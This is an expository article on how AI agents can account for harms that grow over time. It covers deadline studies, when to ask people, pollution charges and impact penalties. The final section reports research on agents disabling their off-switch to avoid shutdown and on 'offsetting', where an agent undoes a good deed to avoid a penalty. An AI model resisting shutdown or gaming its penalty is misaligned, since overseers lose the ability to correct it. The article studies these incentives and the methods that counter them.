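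The score is the average of two shares: how often the model calls the tool when people think it should, and how often it answers directly when people think that is enough. A model that always calls the tool, or never does, gets 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models got just over 55%. With the time printed on every message, none got more than 65%.

Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, including when nothing could have changed. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, perhaps because they used the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time. Reasoning made little difference, and the Qwen3 models seldom used the timestamps they were given, mentioning one in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces.

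A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer instruction with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few other models. Cheng and colleagues also trained open models of up to eight billion parameters on the human judgments, which produced large gains. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% figure may not hold for current models.

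The standard in this test is what people would want from an assistant, so an outdated answer counts as a failure towards the user. In the tank example, an agent that still relies on day 0's reading of 10 on day 7, when the leak does 63 units of harm a day, misleads the owner, but the neighbours lose the water. An agent could match human judgment perfectly on this test and still give no weight to the people the outdated reading endangers.

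### A countdown against a nudge

A deadline tests whether an agent changes its behaviour as time runs out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate a job offer with seven terms, including salary, starting date and location. Each negotiation had a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Messages were timed at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech, so a typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds.

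Some pairs learned the time limit only at the start, while others also saw, before every turn, how many seconds remained. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which ran ChatGPT at the time, pairs without the countdown reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, and pairs with it did so in 97 of 300. The offers were about equally good in both groups, but agents with the countdown were much more likely to accept one. The pattern held when the speaking delay was removed and the deadlines were shortened to match. With a 30-second deadline, the countdown raised the rate of deals from 1% to 84%.

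The agents knew how to negotiate. When the limit was a number of messages instead of seconds, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time, even with only five messages. The pairs that nearly always failed under a time limit had exchanged more than that, 6.7 messages on average. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the two settings differ in other ways too, since agents with a message limit have no reason to keep their messages short.

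A further test replaced the countdown with a fixed phrase before every turn, "Deadline approaching-act with urgency." The phrase gave no information about the time left, yet it produced more deals than the countdown overall, with the clearest advantage at 360 seconds. The agents therefore had trouble using the time left to decide when to settle, as well as knowing how much time was left.

In a May 2026 follow-up, the agents were told to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The percentages are rates of agreement across all three deadlines.

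| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown | Agent estimates the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

The best method differed from model to model. In the original experiment, only five of ten model configurations showed a statistically significant gain from the countdown. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off showed no such gain, reaching a deal in 31% of negotiations without the countdown and 32% with it. With reasoning on, it did gain, but only from 0% to 3%. It wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and ran out of time after about two messages. There was no human comparison group, so nobody knows how well people would do with a limit stated only once.

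If a developer responded to the fixed phrase's success by putting "act with urgency" in every agent's instructions, the agents would be told to act with the same urgency on day 0 as on day 7. This is much like a flat charge for delay, and no flat charge made the scheduling agent choose day 7. The phrase also doesn't specify whose loss is urgent. In these negotiations, the two parties bear the loss from a missed deadline. An agent told only to act with urgency could hurry to secure the owner's discount as easily as to stop the leak.

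### When to stop and ask a person

Much of an agent's delay comes from waiting for people. An agent that lacks a piece of information can look for it or ask its user, who may not be available. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, treat this as a problem of minimising expected cost when several agents share one person. For each agent's task, the cost is

w × periods until the task is finished + c × searches + κ × questions sent + η × questions answered

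Here w is the delay weight, c is the cost of a search, κ is the cost of interrupting the person with a question, and η is the cost of the person's time in answering. The agent can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

Take a scheduling agent that needs to know the owner's spending limit before it can book the repair, and has nothing else to do in the meantime. There is a 50% chance that the limit is in the owner's old emails, and one search settles whether it is. The owner is available in half of all periods. A search costs 0.1, and sending a question and answering it cost 1 each. With p for the chance that the emails contain the limit and a for the chance that the owner is available, the expected costs are

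search first: w + c + (1 − p)(κ + w/a + η)

ask at once: κ + w + aη + (1 − a)[c + (1 − p)(w/a + η)]

In the second case, the agent searches the emails only if the owner turns out to be away.

| Delay weight | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per period | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 per period | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 in the first period, then 30% more each period | 3.96 | 3.73 |

At a weight of 1, the agent should search first to spare the owner, and at 2 it should ask immediately. The choice changes at 1.4. If each period of delay causes a loss of 1 to the owner and another 1 to the neighbours, an agent that counts only the owner's loss will search first, although asking would make the total loss smaller. Wang and colleagues keep the weight constant over time. The last row shows that growth alone can also change the choice, because the harm keeps rising during the wait of unknown length that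 follows a failed search.

The main result is that an agent's own uncertainty doesn't determine when it should ask. With a delay weight of 1 and the same costs, an agent with one period of other work to do should ask at once, because the owner can reply while it works. The chance that the owner has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. An agent therefore shouldn't be judged by how rarely it asks.

The order in which the person should answer the waiting agents depends on all of their tasks together. In one example, task A is urgent but its agent can probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and the records probably won't help. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.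 So no score calculated from one task at a time can always give the right order.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates, for each pair of tasks, how much they delay each other by sharing a person. If both agents can only wait, the estimate is the smaller delay weight divided by the chance that the person is available. For weights of 4 and 1 and a 50% chance, it is 2. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the rule's loss was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. It was 18% to 31% lower than the losses of three simple rules, such as always asking.

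Another test used agents built on gpt-6.1-sol, each choosing a supplier whose delivery time met an unstated limit. The agents made no mistakes, so the differences came from the timing of questions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the rule saved 11% compared with a version that ignored the other agents. With only ten sets of tasks, the saving varied widely, though the paper's model predicted a similar average of 9%.

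This objective counts the delay that one agent causes to other tasks, but only tasks of the same user. The neighbours have no task in the queue, so they have no delay weight. A designer can add their loss to the weight of the tank repair, as in the example above. Wang and colleagues leave the option of acting on a guess to future work. For a growing leak, booking a crew provisionally and correcting the price limit later could well be better than searching or asking.

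### A charge that rises with elapsed time

Some agents must choose among many sources of information and decide when to stop looking. Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, scores each possible query a by

U(a) = expected reduction in uncertainty − α[λ(C + Ω(a)) + β(t + τ(a))]

The middle term is a penalty for network congestion, made up of the existing load C and the load Ω(a) that the query adds. In the last term, t is the elapsed time and τ(a) is the time the query will take. The constants α, λ and β set the weight of these penalties. The agent makes the query with the highest score and stops when no score is above zero.

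In the medical simulation, a blood test takes 5 units of time and an MRI scan takes 45. If we ignore congestion, subtract 0.01 per unit of time and assume that the blood test would reduce uncertainty by 0.3 and the scan by 0.6, the test initially scores 0.25 and the scan 0.15, so the agent orders the test. After 30 units of time, another equally informative test would score −0.05, so the agent would act on what it already knew.

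In the continuous version of Di Gioia's model, the time charge accrues at a rate of βt, so the total grows with the square of the time. Di Gioia calls the charge linear, but only its rate is. A rising rate suits the tank better than a flat charge does. If the rate rises by the same amount each day and the ten-day total is the correct 426, the scheduling agent starts on day 6, with a true total of 828, almost as good as the best result of 826. This result depends on measuring t from the start of the leak rather than from the agent's first query.

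Among the recent studies, this one comes closest to treating an external harm. The simulation tracks the patient's "viability", which falls with time, but the agent's objective contains a time charge in its place. Di Gioia reports a gain of 36 viability points over an agent that ignores these charges, and 33 points on a similar measure in a simulation of network security. However, each query in the medical simulation multiplies viability by e^(−βτ/100), with the same β as in the agent's charge. The charge is therefore already tied to how fast the harm grows, which the designer of a real agent has to guess. The patient is also the person the agent is there to help, so the results don't show how the charge would affect anyone else, such as a second patient in the waiting room.

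### When the plan breaks

An agent may have booked the right day and then learn that the crew has cancelled. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models the choice among mending the plan, making a new one and giving up the goal. Let d be the fraction of the plan that the disruption affects, counting every later step that depended on a broken one. With n steps in the plan, the values are

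mend: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ n δ_R(d)

new plan: V − c_P − σ n δ_P

give up: W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how far the repaired plan falls short of it. The c terms are the costs of revising, the δ terms measure how much of the plan changes, and W is the value of the best alternative to pursuing the goal. σ is a penalty per changed step for the trouble the change causes people and other agents who rely on the plan.

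Tewari proves that, under mild assumptions, the agent should mend the plan if the damage is below a threshold. Above it, the agent should replace the plan, or give up if even a new plan isn't worth making. For example, suppose a ten-step plan has Δ(d) = 60d, c_R(d) = 20d, δ_R(d) = 0.4d, c_P = 30 and δ_P = 0.8, and giving up is worth little. If nobody else relies on the plan (σ = 0), the agent should mend it as long as the damage affects less than 37.5% of it. At σ = 2, the threshold rises to about 52%, and once σ reaches 12.5, mending is always better than replanning.

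How the steps in a plan depend on each other also matters. If each of ten steps depends on the one before, a failure at a random step affects 5.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the ten steps are split into two independent chains of five, the average is 3.

These results are about a model. A numerical check of 1.6 million cases confirmed that the theorems follow from the model's assumptions, and the model broadly reproduces the results of a benchmark of travel-planning agents in which no single strategy always won. Neither finding establishes what σ should be, and Tewari leaves that choice to whoever deploys the agent.

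Delay matters only through the cost of revising, which depends on how deeply the plan is damaged and not on the date. When a harm grows over time, the date matters too. If collecting new quotes takes three days longer than getting another crew from the same contractor, the extra wait adds 40 to the harm to the neighbours when the cancellation comes on day 0 and 148 when it comes on day 5, so the case for the faster revision is stronger the later the plan breaks.

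The charge σ covers losses to other people only if they have arranged their affairs around the existing plan, and it can stop the agent from making a change that would benefit others. In the leaking-tank example, moving the crew from day 10 to day 7 lowers the combined cost to the owner and the neighbours by 100. If the charge for the inconvenience of changing the agreed date were more than 100, the agent would leave the crew on day 10, even with the neighbours' loss in its objective.

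## Charging an agent for harm that builds up

Tewari's σ penalizes an agent for the trouble that a changed plan causes other people. Economists have long proposed charging polluters in a similar way. In the 1920s Arthur Pigou argued for taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others, and economists now call such a tax a Pigouvian charge. If a factory gains 8 from a batch that does 10 of harm downstream, a charge of 10 makes the batch unprofitable. If the factory gains 12, it is still worth making the batch and paying the charge, and the gain exceeds the harm by 2. The factory's owner doesn't have to know or care about the people downstream, because the charge already reflects the harm to them.

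The designer of an AI agent subtracts the charge from the agent's reward. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to all externalities, which include external benefits as well as harms, and adds to the agent's reward for benefits. The charge is harder to set when harm builds up, because something the agent releases today may still be doing damage long after its task is over.

### The price of one unit

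Suppose an agent releases a pollutant into a lake. S(t) is the stock of pollutant at step t, e(t) is the amount the agent adds, and δ is the fraction that breaks down in each step:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + e(t)

Each unit of stock does damage d(t) per step. A unit added now is in the lake from the next step on, and after k steps (1 − δ)^(k−1) of it remains. With a discount factor γ, the damage it will still do is worth

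τ(t) = γd(t+1) + γ²(1 − δ)d(t+2) + γ³(1 − δ)²d(t+3) + …

This sum is the right charge for the unit. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and a constant d of 1, the first three terms are 0.95, 0.81 and 0.69. Each term is 0.855 times the one before, so the series adds up to

τ = γd / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) = 0.95 / 0.145 ≈ 6.55

A designer who charged only for the next step's damage would set the price at 0.95, about a seventh of the correct figure.

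Now let d grow by 3% per step, perhaps because more people draw water from the lake each year. The charge becomes

τ(t) = 1.03γd(t) / (1 − 1.03γ(1 − δ))

which is about 8.20 when d(t) is 1. Because it is proportional to d(t), it also rises by 3% per step and doubles in about 24 steps. If the designer leaves the charge at 6.55, an agent that gains 7 from releasing a unit will go ahead, although the unit does 8.20 of damage.

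A rising charge doesn't always give the agent a reason to hurry. With γ = 0.95, the charge for a unit released one step later is 3% higher but is discounted by 5%, so postponing the release slightly reduces the discounted charge. Delay adds to the total when the agent keeps releasing the pollutant while it waits.

The agent receives the full charge at the moment of release, so even an agent with a horizon of one step takes the whole 8.20 into account, although nearly all the damage comes later. The designer has to look ahead instead, by forecasting d and choosing a discount factor that suits the people harmed. The calculation also assumes that d is the same however much pollutant is already in the lake. If the hundredth unit does more damage than the first, the right charge depends on what everyone else will release later.

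If the objective charges the agent τ(t) for every unit it adds, the discounted charges equal all the damage in the lake except the damage from the original stock. With d constant at 1, each original unit will cause damage of 1/0.145, or about 6.90. Leaving this out of the charges makes no difference as long as the agent can only add to the stock.

### Agents that learn under a charge

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) simulates an agent that moves along a line towards a goal and is rewarded only for reaching it quickly. A fast action pollutes heavily and a slow one moderately. A detour lowers the agent's reward but reduces the accumulated pollution. The pollution carries over from step to step and lowers the reward of a second party, the principal, at every step and again at the end.

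The agent trained on its own reward nearly always chose the fast action, and pollution accumulated. In a second version, the principal paid a fixed subsidy for each detour. The agent then took more detours early in each episode. Average welfare (the sum of both parties' rewards) rose, and less pollution remained at the end. Helou charts these changes but doesn't give their size. The comparison covers only this subsidy and no subsidy, so we can't tell how close the agent came to the best possible behaviour.

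The subsidy also differs from a Pigouvian charge. Helou set it to cover what the detour costs the agent instead of what the pollution costs the principal. The principal, who suffers the harm, pays the subsidy, and the agent can still pollute for free. Because the subsidy is the same in every state, the agent would receive it for a detour even when there was nothing left to clean, and it wouldn't increase if the damage per unit of pollution did.

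Helou's main theorem is about a more careful scheme than the one in the simulation. The principal first finds the smallest payment that makes the agent choose a given action in a given state. It offers an amount over many episodes, observes how often the agent takes the action, and halves the range of possible payments each time. It then uses the payments it has found to steer the agent. The average shortfall from the best possible welfare shrinks towards zero, provided the agent learns well from its own rewards and every state occurs often enough. A leak that happens once doesn't provide this series of episodes, and the tank would keep leaking while the principal searched for the right payment.

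LOPT, the method of Hua and colleagues, learns the charge as well. It adds a central "tax planner" to a group of agents that each pursue their own reward. At every step the planner observes the whole state and everyone's actions, takes a percentage of each agent's reward, and redistributes what it collects as allowances. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, so it learns by trial and error which rates raise the total.

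Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the best attainable total minus the total that results when this agent acts as it does and all the others act optimally. A charge set this way can be too low. Waiting from day 7 to day 10 to repair the tank saves the owner 150 and costs the neighbours 250, so the total falls by 100. A scheduling agent charged 100 for waiting would still gain 50, so the charge has to equal the neighbours' full loss of 250. The planner doesn't rely on this definition in practice. It searches for whatever rates raise the total, so the theorem about it shows only that the learned charges will be "qualitatively equivalent" to the ideal ones, and only if we ignore how the agents influence one another.

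The first test was a small game called Escape Room. One agent earns 10 points by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses a point. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed completely. Agents trained with LOPT reached the best possible total, 9 points with two players and 8 with three, because the planner taxed the agent at the door and rewarded those at the lever.

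The other test, Cleanup, involves a stock of waste in a water supply. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick, and apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up. Cleaning earns nothing. The waste appears without any agent producing it, and each episode begins with so much that no apples grow. In an example with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner, two divided their time and two only picked apples. The planner taxed the two pickers heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance. The tax therefore charged the pickers for a harm that they hadn't caused but had left others to clear.

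Hua and colleagues report higher and steadier total rewards than earlier methods achieved. But in their game the waste harms only players, and the planner can read each player's reward. The tank's neighbours aren't players, so a planner that maximised the combined rewards of the owner and the contractor would learn charges that omit the harm to the neighbours.

### What the price-setter has to know

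In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) survey ways of making agents pay for the harm they do. They point out that a Pigouvian charge requires a central authority that knows the harm per unit fairly accurately and can enforce payment. Under a cap-and-trade system, the authority issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of harm, and the agents set the price by trading them.

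The authority still has to choose the cap, and for a stock it has to work backwards from the level it can accept. If agents add e units per step, the stock settles at e/δ, so five permits per step in the lake example would eventually lead to a stock of 50. If the damage per unit keeps growing, the authority also has to reduce the number of permits over time.

Another approach is to ask the people affected. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each party reports how much it values every option, and the mechanism selects the option with the highest total reported value. Each party then pays the amount by which its presence makes the others worse off, so no party can gain by misreporting its values.

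For the tank, the options are the start days. The owner's agent values day t at 50t, the amount the owner saves, and the neighbours value it at minus their loss. The total is highest on day 7, when the owner saves 350 and the neighbours lose 176. If only the neighbours' values counted, the choice would be day 0 and they would lose nothing, so the agent pays 176, the harm done by waiting.

But the rule also applies to the neighbours. Without them, the agent would have chosen day 10 and saved 500. Their presence makes the owner 150 worse off, so they must pay 150 on top of losing 176. Ng and colleagues describe a similar oddity, in which a seller has to pay to keep his own goods. The mechanism's guarantee that nobody loses by taking part holds only if no valuation is negative, so it doesn't cover harms, which are negative valuations.

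The neighbours must also be able to predict their loss. If they looked only three days ahead, they would report a loss of 40 for every start from day 3 onwards, and the mechanism would choose day 10.

### An official schedule for greenhouse gases

The social cost of greenhouse gases is the most developed official schedule of a rising external harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines it as the monetary value of the future net damage from adding one ton of a gas to the atmosphere in a given year. This is τ(t) for the whole planet. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a value for each emission year from 2020 to 2080. The table shows some of them, in 2020 dollars per metric ton.

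| Year of emission | CO₂ at 2.5% | CO₂ at 2.0% | CO₂ at 1.5% | Methane at 2.5% | Methane at 2.0% | Methane at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 120 | 190 | 340 | 1,300 | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| 2030 | 140 | 230 | 380 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| 2040 | 170 | 270 | 430 | 2,700 | 3,300 | 4,200 |
| 2050 | 200 | 310 | 480 | 3,500 | 4,200 | 5,300 |
| 2080 | 280 | 410 | 600 | 5,800 | 6,800 | 8,200 |

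The percentages are near-term discount rates, and the rates decline for years further in the future. EPA combined projections of population, income and emissions with a climate model, used three different damage estimates to put a monetary value on the warming, and averaged the results. The values rise over time because a ton emitted later adds to warming in a hotter climate and affects a larger economy.

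At the 2.0% rate, the value for carbon dioxide rises by about 1.3% a year between 2020 and 2080, and the value for methane by about 2.4%. The discount rate matters much more for carbon dioxide than for methane, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, while methane breaks down within a decade or so. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplies the 2020 value by 2.8 for carbon dioxide and by 1.8 for methane. In the lake formula, γ likewise matters more when the stock breaks down slowly. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.98 increases the charge by 27% if a tenth of the stock breaks down at each step, but doubles it if only a hundredth does.

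EPA prepared the report for a rule on methane from oil and gas production, where the harm often comes from a leak. Suppose a well leaks one ton of methane a day and postponing the repair saves $1,500 a day. With the 2020 values and a discount rate of 2.0%, an agent would repair the well at once, because the leak does $1,600 of damage a day. At 2.5%, the damage is $1,300 a day, and the agent would wait. With the 2030 values, it would repair the well at once at all three rates.

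EPA thinks its figures are probably too low because they omit most damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification and abrupt changes in the climate. EPA acknowledges that leaving out a type of damage implicitly values it at zero. An agent that used the schedule would leave out the same damage.

The schedule no longer has official backing. In January 2025, Executive Order 14154 disbanded the working group that had produced earlier federal estimates. Clark's White House memo of May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, ended the policy of maintaining a uniform estimate and told agencies they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Under the memo, when a statute requires agencies to consider emissions, they should do the minimum and normally count only domestic effects.

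The government has since withdrawn much of the regulation that used such estimates. In February 2026 it revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. In *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) call this finding the bedrock of federal climate policy and expect several legal challenges to the repeal. Zycher (2026) reports in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* that the administration announced in late October 2026 that it would also rescind the limits on methane leaks. EPA had apparently prepared the report for the rule that set those limits.

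Clark argues that the uncertainties are too great, and that weighing doubtful dollar figures against more concrete costs leads to bad decisions. The uncertainties he lists include future growth, population, technology, the discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. In an article by Lisa Friedman, the economist Michael Greenstone replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. In 2008, a federal appeals court had sent back a fuel-economy rule that gave no value to reducing emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

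The court's argument seems stronger for an agent's objective. An official who leaves out the dollar figure can still weigh the harm by judgment, but an agent whose objective has no term for the harm gives it zero weight. A developer who doubts the schedule can run the agent with several values from it and see whether the plan changes, as it did for the well in 2020.

### A harm the agent did not start

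Now let the stock be the daily harm from the leaking tank. It grows by 30% a day, so δ is −0.3. The scheduling agent adds nothing to the stock, so e(t) is zero every day. A charge on additions is therefore zero at any price, and the agent waits until day 10, as it did when its objective left out the neighbours.

The designer could instead charge the agent each day for the level of the stock, whoever caused it. The charge is then 10 on day 0, 13 on day 1 and so on until the repair, and the agent starts the repair on day 7. Or the designer could reward the agent for the harm the repair prevents, compared with a repair on day 10.

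| Scheme | Start day | Repair bill | Charge or payment | Agent's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on additions | 10 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Charge on the level | 7 | 650 | pays 176 | 826 |
| Payment for harm prevented | 7 | 650 | receives 250 | 400 |

The last two schemes lead to the same decision because they differ by a fixed 426, the harm that ten days of leaking would do. Ng and colleagues describe a similar choice between two payments. If no crew can come before day 2, the neighbours lose at least 23 whatever happens. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment above leaves out this unavoidable loss and charges the agent 153. A variant called the Team mechanism drops the comparison with the others' best outcome and charges the full 176. It also pays the neighbours the owner's saving of 350, so it needs money from outside.

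The fixed difference matters if the agent or its owner can refuse the job. If a repair firm's agent had to pay for the level of every leak it took on, the firm would avoid the worst leaks or add the expected charge to its price. A payment for prevented harm attracts firms to those leaks, but someone has to fund it.

A charge on the level also loses the advantage of charging for all the damage in advance. If an agent releases a unit into the lake and leaves after one step, it is charged 0.95 for a unit that will do 6.55 of damage. The designer can correct this with a final charge for the stock the agent leaves behind. An advantage of charging on the level is that the designer only has to measure today's stock, not forecast how long it will last. The agent still needs a forecast to plan well. The charge also gives the agent a reason to prefer a low reading, so somebody else should control the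 gauge.

Several agents may be able to stop the same leak. If three share the charge equally, each counts only a third of the neighbours' loss. That is below the 0.47 weight at which the loss began to affect the scheduling agent's plan, so all three wait until day 10. If each pays the full charge, each has enough reason to act but would rather let another pay for the repair, since the repair would end its own charge too. A payment made only to the agent that does the repair avoids this problem.

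Payments for removing harm have to change with time. Suppose the designer pays a flat 5 for each unit of daily harm that the repair stops. The repair earns 314 on day 7 and 689 on day 10 because the leak has grown, so the agent waits. The correct payment per unit falls from 42.6 on day 0 to 4.0 on day 7, because fewer days remain on which an earlier repair makes a difference.

Rewarding removal while leaving additions free creates a worse incentive, because an agent can then make a mess just to be rewarded for cleaning it up. Charging for additions at the same rate removes this gain. In the lake example with constant damage, the agent is charged 6.55 for releasing a unit and credited 5.60, after discounting, for removing what is left of it one step later. Its net loss of 0.95 equals the damage the unit did in the meantime.

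## Penalising impact without listing the harms

A charge on pollution works only if somebody has named the pollutant and estimated its damage. Impact penalties are an attempt to do without that list. The designer charges the agent for changing its surroundings at all, on the assumption that people have already arranged most of the world to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is probably a bad one. Lindner and colleagues write the agent's reward at step t as

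R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ × d(sₜ, bₜ)

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The baseline bₜ is the state the world would be in under some default course of events. The function d measures how far the actual state sₜ deviates from the baseline, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty.

When a harm grows by itself, the effect of an impact penalty depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a default course of events in which a tank keeps leaking, mending the tank counts as a deviation and is penalised.

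### Three baselines

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in grid worlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. With the starting-state baseline, bₜ is always the state in which the agent began. With the inaction baseline, bₜ is the state the world would have reached by step t if the agent had done nothing from the start. With the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2019), bₜ is the state the world would have reached if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and only then done nothing.

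The starting-state baseline penalises the agent for every change, whoever causes it. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so with two of the three deviation measures the agent took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction baselines prevent it because the customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

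In another test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks by default, so the agent is penalised at every remaining step that the vase is intact. In many versions of the test, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do this because the agent is penalised for the rescue only once, at the step that earns the points, and an intact vase is the default from then on.

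A growing harm strengthens the incentive to offset. The penalty for a mended tank rises as the default gets worse, whereas the penalty for an intact vase is the same at every step. If the deviation is the difference in daily harm to the neighbours, an agent that repairs the tank on day 7 receives a penalty of 63 that day, 82 on day 8 and 106 on day 9. If it earned its reward on completing the repair, it would have more reason each day to remove the patch.

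Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, which it usually isn't on a highway. Lindner and colleagues add that even the inaction baseline from the initial state fails if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) extend the problem to any job that does harm when suddenly interrupted.

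### What counts as a deviation

A purely physical measure of deviation gives absurd results. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that within a billion years the planets will leave their present orbits. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. One proposal is to describe the world by billions of chosen features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, and penalise changes in them. Most later work instead measures what the agent could still achieve from its current state.

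The simplest such measure asks whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It takes its highest value, 1, after any irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability is more sensitive. Let R(x; y) be γ raised to the number of steps that the fastest route from x to y takes, or zero if there is no route. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set S:

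d = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. If we ignore travel time, all four are reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, a deviation of 0.75.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary rewards:

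penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the total the agent could earn after doing nothing, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and found that as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that most goals share requirements. A spilled can of paint or a broken machine interferes with many different goals.

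The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalised for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from escaping shutdown. An agent that escapes shutdown can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, the agent is also penalised for improvements. Lindner and colleagues note that such a penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

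Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar incentive from a different idea. Side effects matter because somebody may want to use the same surroundings for another task later. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for leaving future tasks achievable. Where actions have certain results, the reward is

β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(Nᵢ(sₜ), Nᵢ(bₜ))

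F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps that task would take from a given state. D is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then, and β is a weight. If γ is 0.9 and putting flowers in a vase would take two steps from both states, that task contributes in proportion to 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent breaks the vase, the task becomes impossible and contributes nothing.

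The "max" filters out tasks that are impossible by default. In the sushi test, the agent took the dish in every episode without this filter and in none with it. The method also worked in puzzles where the agent collects coins and may wedge boxes against walls on the way. With two boxes, an ordinary agent wedged both, while an agent using the exact method wedged neither. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a small neural network to approximate it still wedged about one box per episode on average, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

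### Damage that arrives later

The stepwise baseline by itself misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the break. The usual correction is a rollout, which uses the world model to simulate what would follow the agent's action and what would follow inaction, with the agent doing nothing afterwards in either case. The vase breaks only in the rollout that follows the drop, so the agent is penalised when it drops the vase.

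Turner and colleagues use an off-switch to show how far a one-step comparison can understate an action's impact. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its single auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step it stays on, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can earn 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and earn 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although staying on yields about 250 more reward than shutting down. A rollout that continues past shutdown captures the full difference.

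In the experiments, the agent had to avoid getting a crate stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
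| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, no rollouts | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, with rollouts | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Without rollouts, the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it never completed its task. The full method passes every test, but the only tests in which a harm grows while the agent waits are ones where its task already rewards it for stepping in.

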